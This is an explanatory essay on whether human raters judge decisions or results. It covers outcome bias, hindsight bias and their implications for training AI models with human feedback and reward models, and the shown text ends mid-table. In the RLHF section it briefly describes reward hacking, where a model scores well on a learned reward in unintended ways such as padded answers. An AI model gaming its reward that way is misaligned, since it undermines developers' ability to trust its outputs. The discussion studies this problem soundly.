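# Do Human Raters Judge the Decision or the Result, and What Should AI Models Learn from Them?

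## Good decisions, good results, and how models learn from grades

Voters grade governments and patients grade doctors, usually after the results are known. Such a grade can measure how good the decision was, given what the person choosing knew or could have found out, or it can measure the result, which depends on both the choice and luck.

The distinction matters for AI because developers train models on grades. A rater is a person who scores or compares a model's behaviour, and training pushes the model toward behaviour that raters grade more highly. If raters reward luck, a model may learn to copy decisions that turned out well only by chance. The two questions are therefore whether human raters judge the decision or the result, and what AI models should learn from them.

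### A certain $200 or a spin of the wheel

*Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 25-year-old man who gets a letter inviting him to visit property he has thought of buying. As a prize for visiting, he can choose either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300 and a 20% chance of nothing. A fair roulette wheel decides the gamble, and he has to mail his choice before the spin.

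The standard way to compare the two offers is by expected value, which multiplies each possible prize by its probability and adds up the products:

- Certain prize: 1 × $200 = $200
- Gamble: 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $0 = $240

Someone who cares only about average winnings should take the gamble, which pays $240 on average, $40 more than the other option. Each spin pays either $300 or nothing, so one time in five, a person who chose correctly wins nothing.

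That loss doesn't change the arithmetic. The quality of a decision is how good the choice was given what the decision-maker knew, or could have known, when making it, and the spin comes later. The man who takes the $200 has likewise made the worse choice if he cares only about the average, even when the wheel pays nothing and he looks clever. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet", so whether it is good or bad depends on the stakes and the odds.

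Some people should consider more than the average. Suppose the man owes $200 in rent tomorrow, and he scores how much he wants each prize, with $300 at 100 and nothing at 0. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 100 = 80, so he should prefer the certain $200 if he scores it above 80, which he well might with rent due. Different people can therefore make different good decisions about the same offer. But each person's calculation still uses only the prizes, the odds and what that person wants, none of which depends on where the ball lands.

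*Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World*, a paper on how people reason about the future and the past, holds that an evaluator should consider the information a decision-maker had or failed to obtain. If the letter had printed the odds on the back and the man never turned it over, he could have known them, so his ignorance would be part of the decision and a fair reason to mark him down. The paper applies the same rule to lotteries. A winner deserves congratulations on good luck but no credit for foresight. If anyone deserves blame, both winners and losers do, for buying tickets that lose money on average.

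All of this is standard among decision analysts, but people still find it hard to put into practice. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) calls it natural to assess a decision by its outcome. Its example is a company that judges a hiring decision by how well the new employee performs rather than by whether the company chose thoughtfully or fairly.

### When a result counts as evidence

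A result can be good evidence about a decision, so the company isn't simply making a mistake. The difficulty is knowing when. Baron and Hershey address this by sorting information by who has it. Actor information is what only the decision-maker knew. Judge information is what only the evaluator knows, which normally includes the result. Joint information is what both know. In the story of the prize, the odds and the amounts are joint information, the result of the spin is judge information, and there is no actor information.

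We can change the story so that there is some. Suppose the organisers own two wheels, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out only 20%. A gamble on the bad wheel is worth 0.2 × $300 = $60, so turning down $200 for it is a mistake (again assuming that only average winnings matter). The man knows which wheel he faces, but the evaluator knows only that he gambled and thinks the two wheels are equally likely.

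If 100 such gamblers play, 50 at each wheel, the good wheel produces 10 losers and the bad wheel 40. An evaluator who learns only that a man lost should therefore raise the chance that he chose badly from 50% to 40 in 50, or 80%, so marking him down is reasonable. But if the evaluator also knows that the man was at the good wheel, the loss is no longer evidence about his decision, because every loser at that wheel chose well.

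Baron and Hershey rely on the rule that a result is legitimate evidence about a decision when the decision-maker may have known something the evaluator does not. If the evaluator already knows everything the decision-maker knew, the result is irrelevant.

The rule is narrow. Suppose that neither the man nor the evaluator knows which wheel is in use. As far as the man can tell, his chance of winning is 50%, so the gamble is worth $150 and he should take the $200. If he gambles and wins, he has still chosen badly. Both of them learn something about the wheel from the win, which would help if he had to choose again, but it shouldn't change the grade for the choice he just made. Baron and Hershey also accept using results to learn about the odds. They give the example of drawing a card from a deck of unknown make-up, which gives some information about what the deck contains. Drawing from an ordinary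 deck and putting the card back gives none.

How much weight a result deserves also depends on how common bad decisions are. If only 2 of the 100 gamblers had faced the bad wheel, about 92% of the losers would have chosen well, and an evaluator who blamed every loser would nearly always be wrong. Lipshitz (1995) raised a similar problem in *Judgment by Outcomes*, charging that a later argument by the same two researchers rested on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if A, then B" and "B" to "A". Bad decisions often lead to bad results, but it doesn't follow that a bad result probably came from a bad decision. To find out, one has to count how many of the bad results came from good decisions and how many from bad ones. Lipshitz also held that researchers can study the habit of judging by results without first settling whether it is a bias.

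Outcome bias is rating a decision higher or lower because of its result when the result gives no further information about the quality of the choice. Hindsight bias is a separate error in which people who know a result judge it to have been more predictable than it was. An evaluator with hindsight bias looks at the empty wheel and feels that the odds can't really have been 80%. The two errors can occur together, since a person who misremembers the odds will also misjudge the bet.

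Holding people responsible for harm is different from either error. Baron and Hershey grant that it makes sense, as a general rule, to punish more severely when the consequences are worse, partly because outsiders can rarely establish what the person knew. A penalty may work well for holding someone responsible and still be a poor measure of how well they chose.

### How a grade trains a model

The usual way of turning people's verdicts into model behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to train simulated robots and players of Atari video games. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3, a model that had learned to predict text, and called the result InstructGPT. For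 a language model the procedure runs like this:

1. People write examples of good answers, and developers train the model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to the same request, and raters say which they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. It takes in a request and an answer and puts out a single number, the reward.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

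Raters work in the first two steps. In the last step, the reward model grades answers in their place, because 40 contractors can't read every answer a model writes during training.

The link between a rater's choice and a number is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the formula gives the probability that a rater prefers A as

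P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that only the differences between rewards matter, because adding ten points to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

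The formula includes the rater's verdict but not the reason for it. A rater who preferred A after weighing the odds and a rater who preferred A because it happened to turn out well supply the same data. Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Random errors favour neither side, so they largely cancel out over enough comparisons. A shared bias toward lucky results would not cancel out, because it pushes verdicts in the same direction each time, and a reward model that predicts raters accurately will predict the bias too.

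The final step, reinforcement learning, can then magnify the reward model's errors. Liu and colleagues distinguish the learned reward from the true usefulness of an answer, which nobody observes directly. Raising the learned reward pushes the model toward answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model scores well on the measured reward in a way its designers did not intend; padded or overwrought answers are a familiar example. To limit the damage, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

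This procedure has many variations. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Others replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model that costs much less to use. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program instead of a human or AI judge to check whether the answer is right or the code runs, typically giving 1 for success and 0 for failure.

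### Grading the answer or grading the steps

A check of that kind gives feedback only on the model's final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) calls this outcome supervision and contrasts it with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of the model's reasoning.

A problem from Lightman and colleagues shows how outcome supervision can reward faulty reasoning. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator. If the numerator is x, then 5x = 2(3x − 7), so 5x = 6x − 14, and x = 14. A model could mistakenly write 5x = 6x + 14, correctly get −x = 14, then drop the minus sign and also answer 14. Outcome supervision gives both solutions full marks, while a rater checking each line would catch the wrong sign. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that automatic grading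 of final answers makes this error. Their raters instead marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous steps, such as a valid but unhelpful suggestion.

The cancelled errors are the algebraic cousin of a win on the bad wheel. A grade on the result can't distinguish them from competence.

Process supervision depends on how the steps in a solution are labeled, not just on whether each step gets a score. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained outcome-supervised and process-supervised reward models to score solutions step by step, but used different labels for each. For the outcome-supervised model, every step was labeled correct if the solution's final answer matched the reference and incorrect if it didn't, so the score at any step estimated the chance of eventually getting the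 right answer. For the process-supervised model, human annotators labeled whether the steps so far were correct, so the score estimated whether those steps were correct.

Collecting human labels for each step is slow and expensive. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the alternatives into fully automatic labelling and mixtures of human and automatic work. Some of the automatic methods derive their step labels from final answers, so a step's label still depends on the result.

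### What the rater gets to see

The errors that can enter a grade depend a good deal on what the rater sees. Suppose an AI assistant handles the prize letter for the man and recommends the gamble.

A rater who sees only the recommendation can't have outcome bias about the spin, because it hasn't happened yet. The raters for Ouyang and colleagues likewise compared answers before anyone had acted on them. Such a rater has to predict how the advice would work out, and may prefer a confident, well-written answer to a sound one.

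A rater who sees a recommendation together with its result is tempted to judge the recommendation by the result. Christiano and colleagues showed raters clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent acting and what happened, and told them to "select the one in which better things happen". Raters were to prefer a clip in which the agent shot an enemy ship to one in which it got shot, without worrying about how the agent had got into its situation. A rater might follow that instruction by adding up the rewards within each clip (partial return) or by gauging how far the agent's choices fell short of the best ones available (regret).

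A rater has the most information for judging a decision when the assistant shows every step. If the assistant wrote out 0.8 × $300 = $240 and compared it with $200, the rater can check the calculation and approve the choice regardless of how the spin turned out. But a rater who knows that the man won nothing may read the same steps less charitably.

Hiding results from raters would keep outcome bias out of the grade. This would work for the prize letter, since the rater knows everything the assistant knew. It works less well for an agent that has spent hours in a company's files and has read far more than any rater will. That agent has actor information, so by Baron and Hershey's rule the result of its work is legitimate evidence about its choices, and a rater who couldn't see the result would lose that evidence.

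## How a known result changes the grade given to a decision

To test whether people give results too much weight, Baron and Hershey needed cases in which the result revealed nothing about what the decision-maker knew. They told subjects the odds the decision-maker faced, said the decision-maker knew nothing more, and changed only the result. Stating the odds also helped prevent hindsight bias.

### One operation, two endings

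In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read about 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. (The researchers chose 8% after pilot tests, to make the decision look difficult.) His physician decided to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeded, and in another the man died.

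The students graded the decision from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). Their instructions included a reminder to grade the quality of the thinking. On average they gave the physician's decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. A grade of 1 means "correct, but the opposite would be reasonable too" and 0 means that the decision and its opposite are equally good, so when the man died, the students on average rated the decision about as good as its opposite.

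Across seven matched pairs of cases, students rated successes 0.70 points higher than failures. The gap exceeded a full point when a physician chose between two equally good diagnostic tests, and it disappeared when a physician ordered a worthless one. Students gave the success a higher grade in 44% of individual comparisons, the failure a higher grade in 9%, and both the same grade in 46%. The 46% probably overstates how many judgments were free of bias, because every student graded both versions and many said they had remembered their first grade and repeated it.

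### Grading a spin of the wheel

In the third experiment, 40 students graded choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. One choice was made by the man with the prize letter, who took the 80% chance of $300. On average, the students graded his choice 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four such pairs of gambles, they graded choices an average of 9.9 points higher after a win than after a loss.

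Results that never happened also affected the students' ratings. If the man took the certain $200, he still found out what the gamble would have paid. Students rated his choice 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300, although he received $200 either way. The average effect of these forgone results was 5.0 points, about half that of real ones.

The students also preferred the certain $200 to the gamble even when the gamble won. A cautious person could defend that preference, but the grades that 41 students gave in the second experiment are harder to defend. In that experiment, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer and had agreed with her physician not to treat it immediately unless the chance reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Among 1,000 such women, 40 of the 50 with cancer would test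 positive, and so would 190 of the 950 without it. A positive result would therefore mean a 17% chance of cancer, which is too low to justify treatment, so the X-ray had costs and risks but no use.

| Physician's choice | Grade if no cancer | Grade if cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Order the useless X-ray | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| Skip it | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The result affected the grades students gave both decisions, but they graded the worse decision higher than the better one whatever the result. Hiding the result from these students would have removed the outcome bias, but they would still have graded the worse decision higher.

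### Raters who reject using results

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in the first experiment whether results should count. Seven said they shouldn't and one was unsure, yet the seven still graded successes higher. Four of the eight said they had ignored the results, but their grades favoured successes by 0.29, 0.43, 0.71 and 1.43 points.

The fourth experiment made this check more systematic by using decision grades only from the 29 students who said that results shouldn't affect their grades. The students also predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. Baron and Hershey report that successes added 2.9 points to the decision grade and 3.4 to predicted competence. Both effects were small, and 62% of the paired competence ratings were identical. But students who favoured lucky decisions also tended to expect lucky physicians to be more competent (the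 two biases had a correlation of 0.85).

In the fifth experiment, the worse decision had the luckier result. The subjects were 111 students in Baron's class on thinking and decision making. Each said how much they would have to be paid, or would pay, to let another student choose gambles for both of them. They then read how that student had chosen between two decks of cards, where a red card paid both students $20 and a black card paid nothing. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards. The other was a "mystery deck" of unknown make-up.

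In two versions of the story, the other student drew from the mystery deck first, put the card back and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching was the right choice only if the student had lost by drawing a black card. If every proportion of red in the mystery deck was equally likely to begin with, drawing a red card raises the chance of red on the next draw from that deck from 50% to 67%, and drawing a black card lowers it to 33%. The chance of red in the ordinary deck is always 50%.

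When the subjects' confidence in a student changed, it usually moved in line with the result. Of the 29 who read about the student who won both draws, 13 became more willing to let that student choose and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the student who lost both, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Most subjects in the experiment didn't change their answer. Among those who did favour a winner or mark down a loser, only one cited the result as a reason, writing that the student "still beat the odds".

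### Seeing one result instead of both

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They registered their plans in advance. The one large change was that each participant saw only one version, in which either the physician or the patient made the decision and the operation either succeeded or failed.

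| Study and decision-maker | Grade after success | Grade after death | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, physician | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| Baron and Hershey, patient | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Psychologists often express such gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Aiyer and colleagues found a d of 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, both large by the standards of psychology. The original study's figures were 0.53 and 0.21, but they were calculated differently because each student graded both versions. The gaps in points, which are easier to compare, were also larger in Aiyer and colleagues' study.

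A rater who approves the operation and then reads the same story with a death at the end can notice that nothing else has changed and repeat the first grade. Someone who sees only the version with the death has no earlier grade to match. A person checking that rater's work would find no obvious error either, because 0 or 1 is a reasonable grade for a risky operation. The bias becomes visible only when someone compares the grades of two groups. A developer who collects one grade for each task an agent finishes has the same problem, so the larger gaps are probably the better guide to that case.

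The change of design may not explain all the growth. Before grading, participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn their attention to the result or led them to think it should matter. Aiyer and colleagues also used only one of the original medical stories and recruited a different kind of participant. Neither study included a group that learned no result, so it isn't clear how much of the gap comes from rewarding success and how much from punishing failure. Participants agreed with one another much more after a success. The standard deviation of their grades, a measure of spread, was about 0.8 points after successes and 1.5 after deaths.

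Aiyer and colleagues also found much more support for using results. When asked whether they should take the result into account, participants answered between 4.1 and 4.5 on average, where 5 meant "definitely yes". They answered after grading, so some may have been justifying what they had just done. Still, most of this larger group don't fit the 1988 picture of people who fall short of their own standard. Only 44 people, about 6%, said that results probably or definitely shouldn't count. (The paper's discussion section at one point reverses their view.) They too rated successes higher than failures, at 1.71 against 0.96 (d = 0.64). With so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08, so the effect could be modest or as large as everyone else's.

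Many raters may therefore disagree with an instruction to ignore results, and those who agree may not manage to follow it.

### Were the raters inferring something real?

One could argue that the raters were being sensible. A physician sees a patient's face, scans and medical history, so a death on the operating table may suggest that the physician missed a warning sign. People used to judging decisions from the outside might reasonably doubt that the 8% risk was all there was to know.

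Baron and Hershey took several steps to keep students from inferring the decision-maker's skill or knowledge from the result. In some cases the patient, who lacked a physician's expertise, made the decision, and in the first experiment these decisions were still rated 0.48 points higher when they succeeded. In the fourth experiment the physician never operated and had no control over who did, so a death couldn't be evidence of the physician's poor surgical skill. Baron and Hershey also told students that the physician knew nothing more than they did and that there was nothing more to discover. In the gambling experiment, a fair roulette wheel determined the result.

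The replication is weaker here because participants were told the 8% figure but not that the physician knew nothing else about this patient. Some of the physician's larger gap could therefore reflect a reasonable suspicion that the physician knew more. Some could also reflect ethical objections, since participants complained that the choice belonged to the patient, and did so more often after a death. The patient's gap of 0.86 points is the safer estimate of bias.

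Subjects may also disbelieve what they're told. Baron and Hershey concede that this might have happened in their experiments, but argue that the judgment would still be biased if the subjects had no good reason for disbelief. Their results also count against disbelief as the main cause. It's easier to imagine that a physician has private knowledge than that a gambler has private knowledge of a fair wheel, so disbelief should produce a bigger effect in medicine. But on the same 60-point scale, the effect averaged about 5 points when physicians chose surgery and 10 points for gambles. The comparison is rough because different students graded the two sets of cases.

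*Outcome Bias Under Pressure* (Jedelhauser, Flepp and colleagues, 2024) reviews several later experiments in which people's pay depended on others' judgments. In one, by Brownback and Kuhn, evaluators punished workers for bad luck even though they could see exactly how much effort each worker had put in and how much luck had contributed. In another, by König-Kersting and colleagues, people rewarded financial agents for good returns even when they had disagreed with the agents' investment strategy beforehand.

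### Why raters do it

Baron and Hershey's main explanation is that people overextend a useful rule. Bad results often do come from bad decisions, and people learn to judge decisions by their results, perhaps by watching others get punished for bad ones. They then apply the rule where it can't work. Some of the students' comments fit this explanation. One student, for example, called the result "an indication of how well the decision was made". The support for using results among Aiyer and colleagues' participants fits it too. But none of these experiments varied how strongly people held the rule, so the evidence for the explanation is indirect.

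A second possibility is that results direct attention. A death makes the risk of death stand out, and a rater who then tries to weigh the arguments afresh can't easily give that risk its proper weight. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking students how important each argument for and against a decision was. If attention explained the bias, arguments for a decision should have seemed more important after it succeeded. They did when physicians decided on surgery, but not when patients decided or in the cancer-testing cases. In the gambling experiment, they did for the result of the chosen option, but not for the foregone result of the other option. The result changed the grades in all of these cases, so attention can explain only part of the bias.

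People may also treat luck as a personal trait. One student wrote that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions". Such a belief would explain why subjects predicted more competence from lucky physicians and wanted lucky students to choose for them again, but the overextended rule would explain both findings equally well. Baron and Hershey didn't test the two explanations against each other.

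People might make a simpler mistake and fail to see how much chance contributed to a result. In experiments, Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, found that people attribute success and failure too strongly to skill or effort. That could explain much of how results affect people's judgments of decisions in sport or business, where nobody states the odds, but it's a less convincing explanation for bets on a roulette wheel with the odds printed beside it.

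Aiyer and colleagues explored three other possible explanations for the bias: how important participants thought results were, how responsible they held the decision-maker, and whether they thought most people would have made the same choice. Only the last explained any of the bias, about 15% of it. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance and describe the finding as an early indication. They also cite work by Sezer and colleagues in which drawing attention to a decision-maker's intentions before the evaluation reduced outcome bias, which suggests a possible remedy even though the cause remains unsettled.

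### Coaches, goalscorers and dismissed managers

Unlike students judging an imaginary surgeon, professional coaches judge their own decisions every week and can lose their jobs if they judge badly. In *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011) first studied 5,661 American football games and later studied basketball.

Their test compares narrow wins with narrow losses. A coach learns something from a heavy defeat, but a one-point loss and a one-point win contain almost the same information about whether the strategy works, so an unbiased coach should respond to them almost identically. In the model, a biased coach updates his view of the strategy based on the margin, as he should, and then counts the win or loss again.

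Suppose a coach is 60% confident that his current plan is the better of two, or odds of 3 to 2. The game is decided by one point, which gives him almost no information about which plan is better, so he should stay at 60% and keep the plan. But suppose he is biased by the result, so that a win doubles his odds and a loss halves them. A win then raises them to 3 to 1, or 75%, and he keeps the plan. A loss lowers them to 3 to 4, or 43%, and he changes it. The model therefore predicts a sudden jump in strategy changes at the line between winning and losing.

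The later version of *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* found that pattern among professional basketball coaches, even after losses that were expected. *The Blame Game*, Price's account for a general audience in Behavioral Scientist, draws on more than 20,000 games and reports that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. The BYU News summary, *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, gives a larger difference, reporting that coaches made changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. According to the researchers' model, hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

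The researchers also looked at how well the other team shoots free throws, which is luck that a coach can hardly influence. Behavioral Scientist reports that when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach became about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but it should be roughly zero. Opponents' free-throw shooting also had almost no correlation with the point spreads set before games, so bettors apparently couldn't foresee this luck either.

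Coaches and investors can learn the wrong lesson from bad luck and abandon a sound plan. Lefgren and colleagues describe an experiment by Ratner and Herbst in which most students picked the investment with the clearly higher expected return. After it did badly, 23% switched to the one with the lower expected return, compared with 2% after it did well.

Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, studied football shots that hit the goal frame. Of these, 10,679 bounced away and 2,387 went in, according to their summary in The Conversation, *Skill vs luck*. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot and found no visible difference in the players' skill or performance. Yet journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. The journalists' ratings are partly defensible,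 because a match rating may properly include goals. The coaches' choice is harder to defend, because the scorers didn't go on to play better.

None of these field studies can rule out hidden information as firmly as a roulette wheel does. A basketball coach watches the whole game and may notice a tired player or a failing defence that never appears in the data. But such problems could explain the jump only if they were much more common after one-point losses than after one-point wins, and teams in the two groups had nearly identical records over the five games before and after. It's more plausible that some coaches change the line-up to reassure owners and fans, or to shake up the players, without thinking the old line-up was a mistake.

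The same uncertainty applies to the dismissal of football managers. Jedelhauser and colleagues measured luck by injuries to opponents' key players in Europe's top five leagues over five seasons. A manager whose opponents happened to be at full strength was more likely to lose his job, especially when the team was below its pre-season target. Good luck lowered the risk of dismissal much less than bad luck raised it. Boards know things about their managers that outsiders don't, but it's hard to see why those things would be related to injuries at other clubs. Jedelhauser and colleagues accept that boards may be appeasing supporters and other interested parties, so we can't tell from the dismissals whether a board mistakes bad luck for bad management or knows the difference and fires the manager anyway.

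## How a known result changes what seems foreseeable

Football directors who dismiss a manager after a run of bad luck may believe that luck didn't affect their decision. Looking back, they may feel that the defeats were coming and that a competent manager would have prepared for them. They then blame him for poor foresight, although the defeats looked foreseeable only after they had happened.

A result can therefore reach a grade by two routes. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, a series of experiments on blame and punishment, draw several versions of them as chains of arrows. In simplified form:

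- Direct route: result → grade
- Foresight route: result → how likely it seems to have been → what the decision-maker should have expected → grade

Baron and Hershey told students the odds, which mostly kept knowledge of the result from changing how foreseeable it seemed. Outside a laboratory, evaluators usually have to estimate the odds themselves after learning what happened.

### Who won the war in Nepal?

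In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know. One account described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and knew the mountains, while the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. The account listed four possible endings.

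One group of students read only this account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended. Each of the four was given a different ending, so three received false information. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the account.

| Ending | Students told no ending | Students told of this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
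| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The British won, but students who believed a false ending also judged that ending more likely. Fischhoff repeated the test with other students and three other events (a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy). In all 24 comparisons, students gave an ending a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds.

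A shift of that size can make a good decision look doubtful. Suppose the prize letter had described the roulette wheel without printing the odds, and an evaluator who didn't know the result would have put the chance of losing at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If news of a loss doubles those odds to 2 to 4, the evaluator's estimate rises to 33%. Using correct arithmetic but an inflated chance of losing, the evaluator then values the gamble at 0.67 × $300, or about $200, which is no better than the certain prize.

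Students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. Those who thought the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' hard-earned caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 among students who knew of no ending and 4.1 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won. Similarly, a reviewer who rereads a file after a disaster is likely to see facts that fit the outcome as warning signs.

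Some of this could be sensible learning. Fischhoff grants that someone who had seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars could properly raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances after hearing of another victory. So in a second experiment, students who had read an ending had to answer as they would have without knowing it. Learning from the result should not affect those answers, but their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points too high on average. In a third experiment, students had to guess what other students, who knew no ending, had answered. Learning an ending raised these guesses by 8.7 points. People who grade someone else's decision after learning the result face much the same task.

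Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that people immediately fit a result into everything else they know about the event. The facts then form a coherent story, and people don't notice that the story has changed. In their review of the field, *Hindsight bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe the problem as being unable to recapture the uncertainty people felt beforehand. Fischhoff also compares hindsight to solving a maze from the exit, which hides the places where someone starting at the entrance could have got lost.

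Attempts to repeat the experiments have had mixed results. The open-science group FORRT lists one success and two failures in its replication catalogue, under *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. In the successful replication, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered repeat of the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil, found no difference between hindsight and foresight. The pooled effect across all its comparisons was only 0.12.

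The wider literature suggests an effect between those two. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. At that size, the average person who knows a result gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. Only 12 of the studies were unpublished, and journals tend to prefer positive findings, so the true average may be lower. An earlier meta-analysis, *Hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a d of about 0.35. It estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task and their familiarity with it.

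In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants rated results as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they had learned them. Yet they also misremembered their earlier expectations as closer to what had happened. A rater who says "nobody could have predicted this" may still misremember how likely the result seemed beforehand.

### A flooded bakery and a permanent injury

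A small change in judged probability can matter a great deal when a verdict depends on a threshold. American negligence law often uses a test from Judge Learned Hand, under which a defendant should have taken a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. The law requires jurors to use the probability as it would have appeared before the accident.

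Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built a case around this formula. A city had opened a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator $100,000 to watch it through the winter, when ice or debris might dam the river. A flood would cost $1,000,000, so hiring the operator made sense only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to half an hour of recorded testimony with slides. Twenty-five of them heard it as a planning hearing and had to decide whether to hire the operator. The rest heard almost identical testimony as jurors in a trial. In their version, the city had decided against an operator, and a loose barge and some ice had then blocked the river, which flooded a bakery. The judge told them to consider only the information available when the city decided.

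Twenty-four percent of the planners would have hired the operator, and the rest would have made the same choice as the city. Of the 26 jurors who received only the standard instructions, 58% held the city liable for negligence because it had not hired one.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a trial, unlike a planning hearing, invites people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that the jurors also gave higher probabilities for a flood, as we would expect if knowing the result made it seem more foreseeable. But jurors who held the city liable gave an average probability of 18%, close to the 16% from planners who wanted the operator. Jurors who didn't hold the city liable and planners who didn't want the operator both averaged about 7%. Some people may have made their decision first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to support it.

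Professional expertise does little to prevent a known outcome from affecting judgment. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 practising anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by 31 percentage points, and changing a permanent injury to a temporary one raised it by 28 points.

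All the reviewers knew that something had gone wrong in every case, so the differences in their ratings come only from the severity of the injury. They rated the care, not the odds of harm, so severity could have affected their ratings in either of two ways. They may have thought that a grave danger should have been easier to spot, or they may simply have been harsher because the patient never recovered.

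Courts can't solve the problem by treating every result as irrelevant. *Finding Error*, a law article, distinguishes hindsight bias from the rational use of an accident as evidence of what a defendant may have known about the risk and now has reason to keep quiet about. Another law article, *Hindsight Evidence*, finds that courts have no systematic way of deciding when a result is evidence of a decision's quality and instead do so in "a scattershot fashion".

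### Can luck change what someone deserves?

Legal penalties often depend on results even when nobody disputes what the defendant knew. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two friends who drive home drunk on icy roads and lose control of their cars. In Massachusetts, the one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a girl faces two and a half to 15 years in prison.

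Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Most people accept that we are responsible only for what we control, and neither driver controlled what was in front of his car. But it also seems wrong to fine someone only $250 for killing a child.

To test which judgments depend on results, Cushman wrote short stories that independently varied what a character wanted, what the character believed and what happened. In one, Jenny is welding metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn his hand or doesn't, either believes the heat will reach it or doesn't, and either burns him or doesn't because he happens to let go. Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong her behaviour was, whether it was permissible, how much blame she deserved, or how much punishment she deserved. Cushman then calculated how much of the variation in the ratings each factor explained.

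| Question | What the person believed | What the person wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
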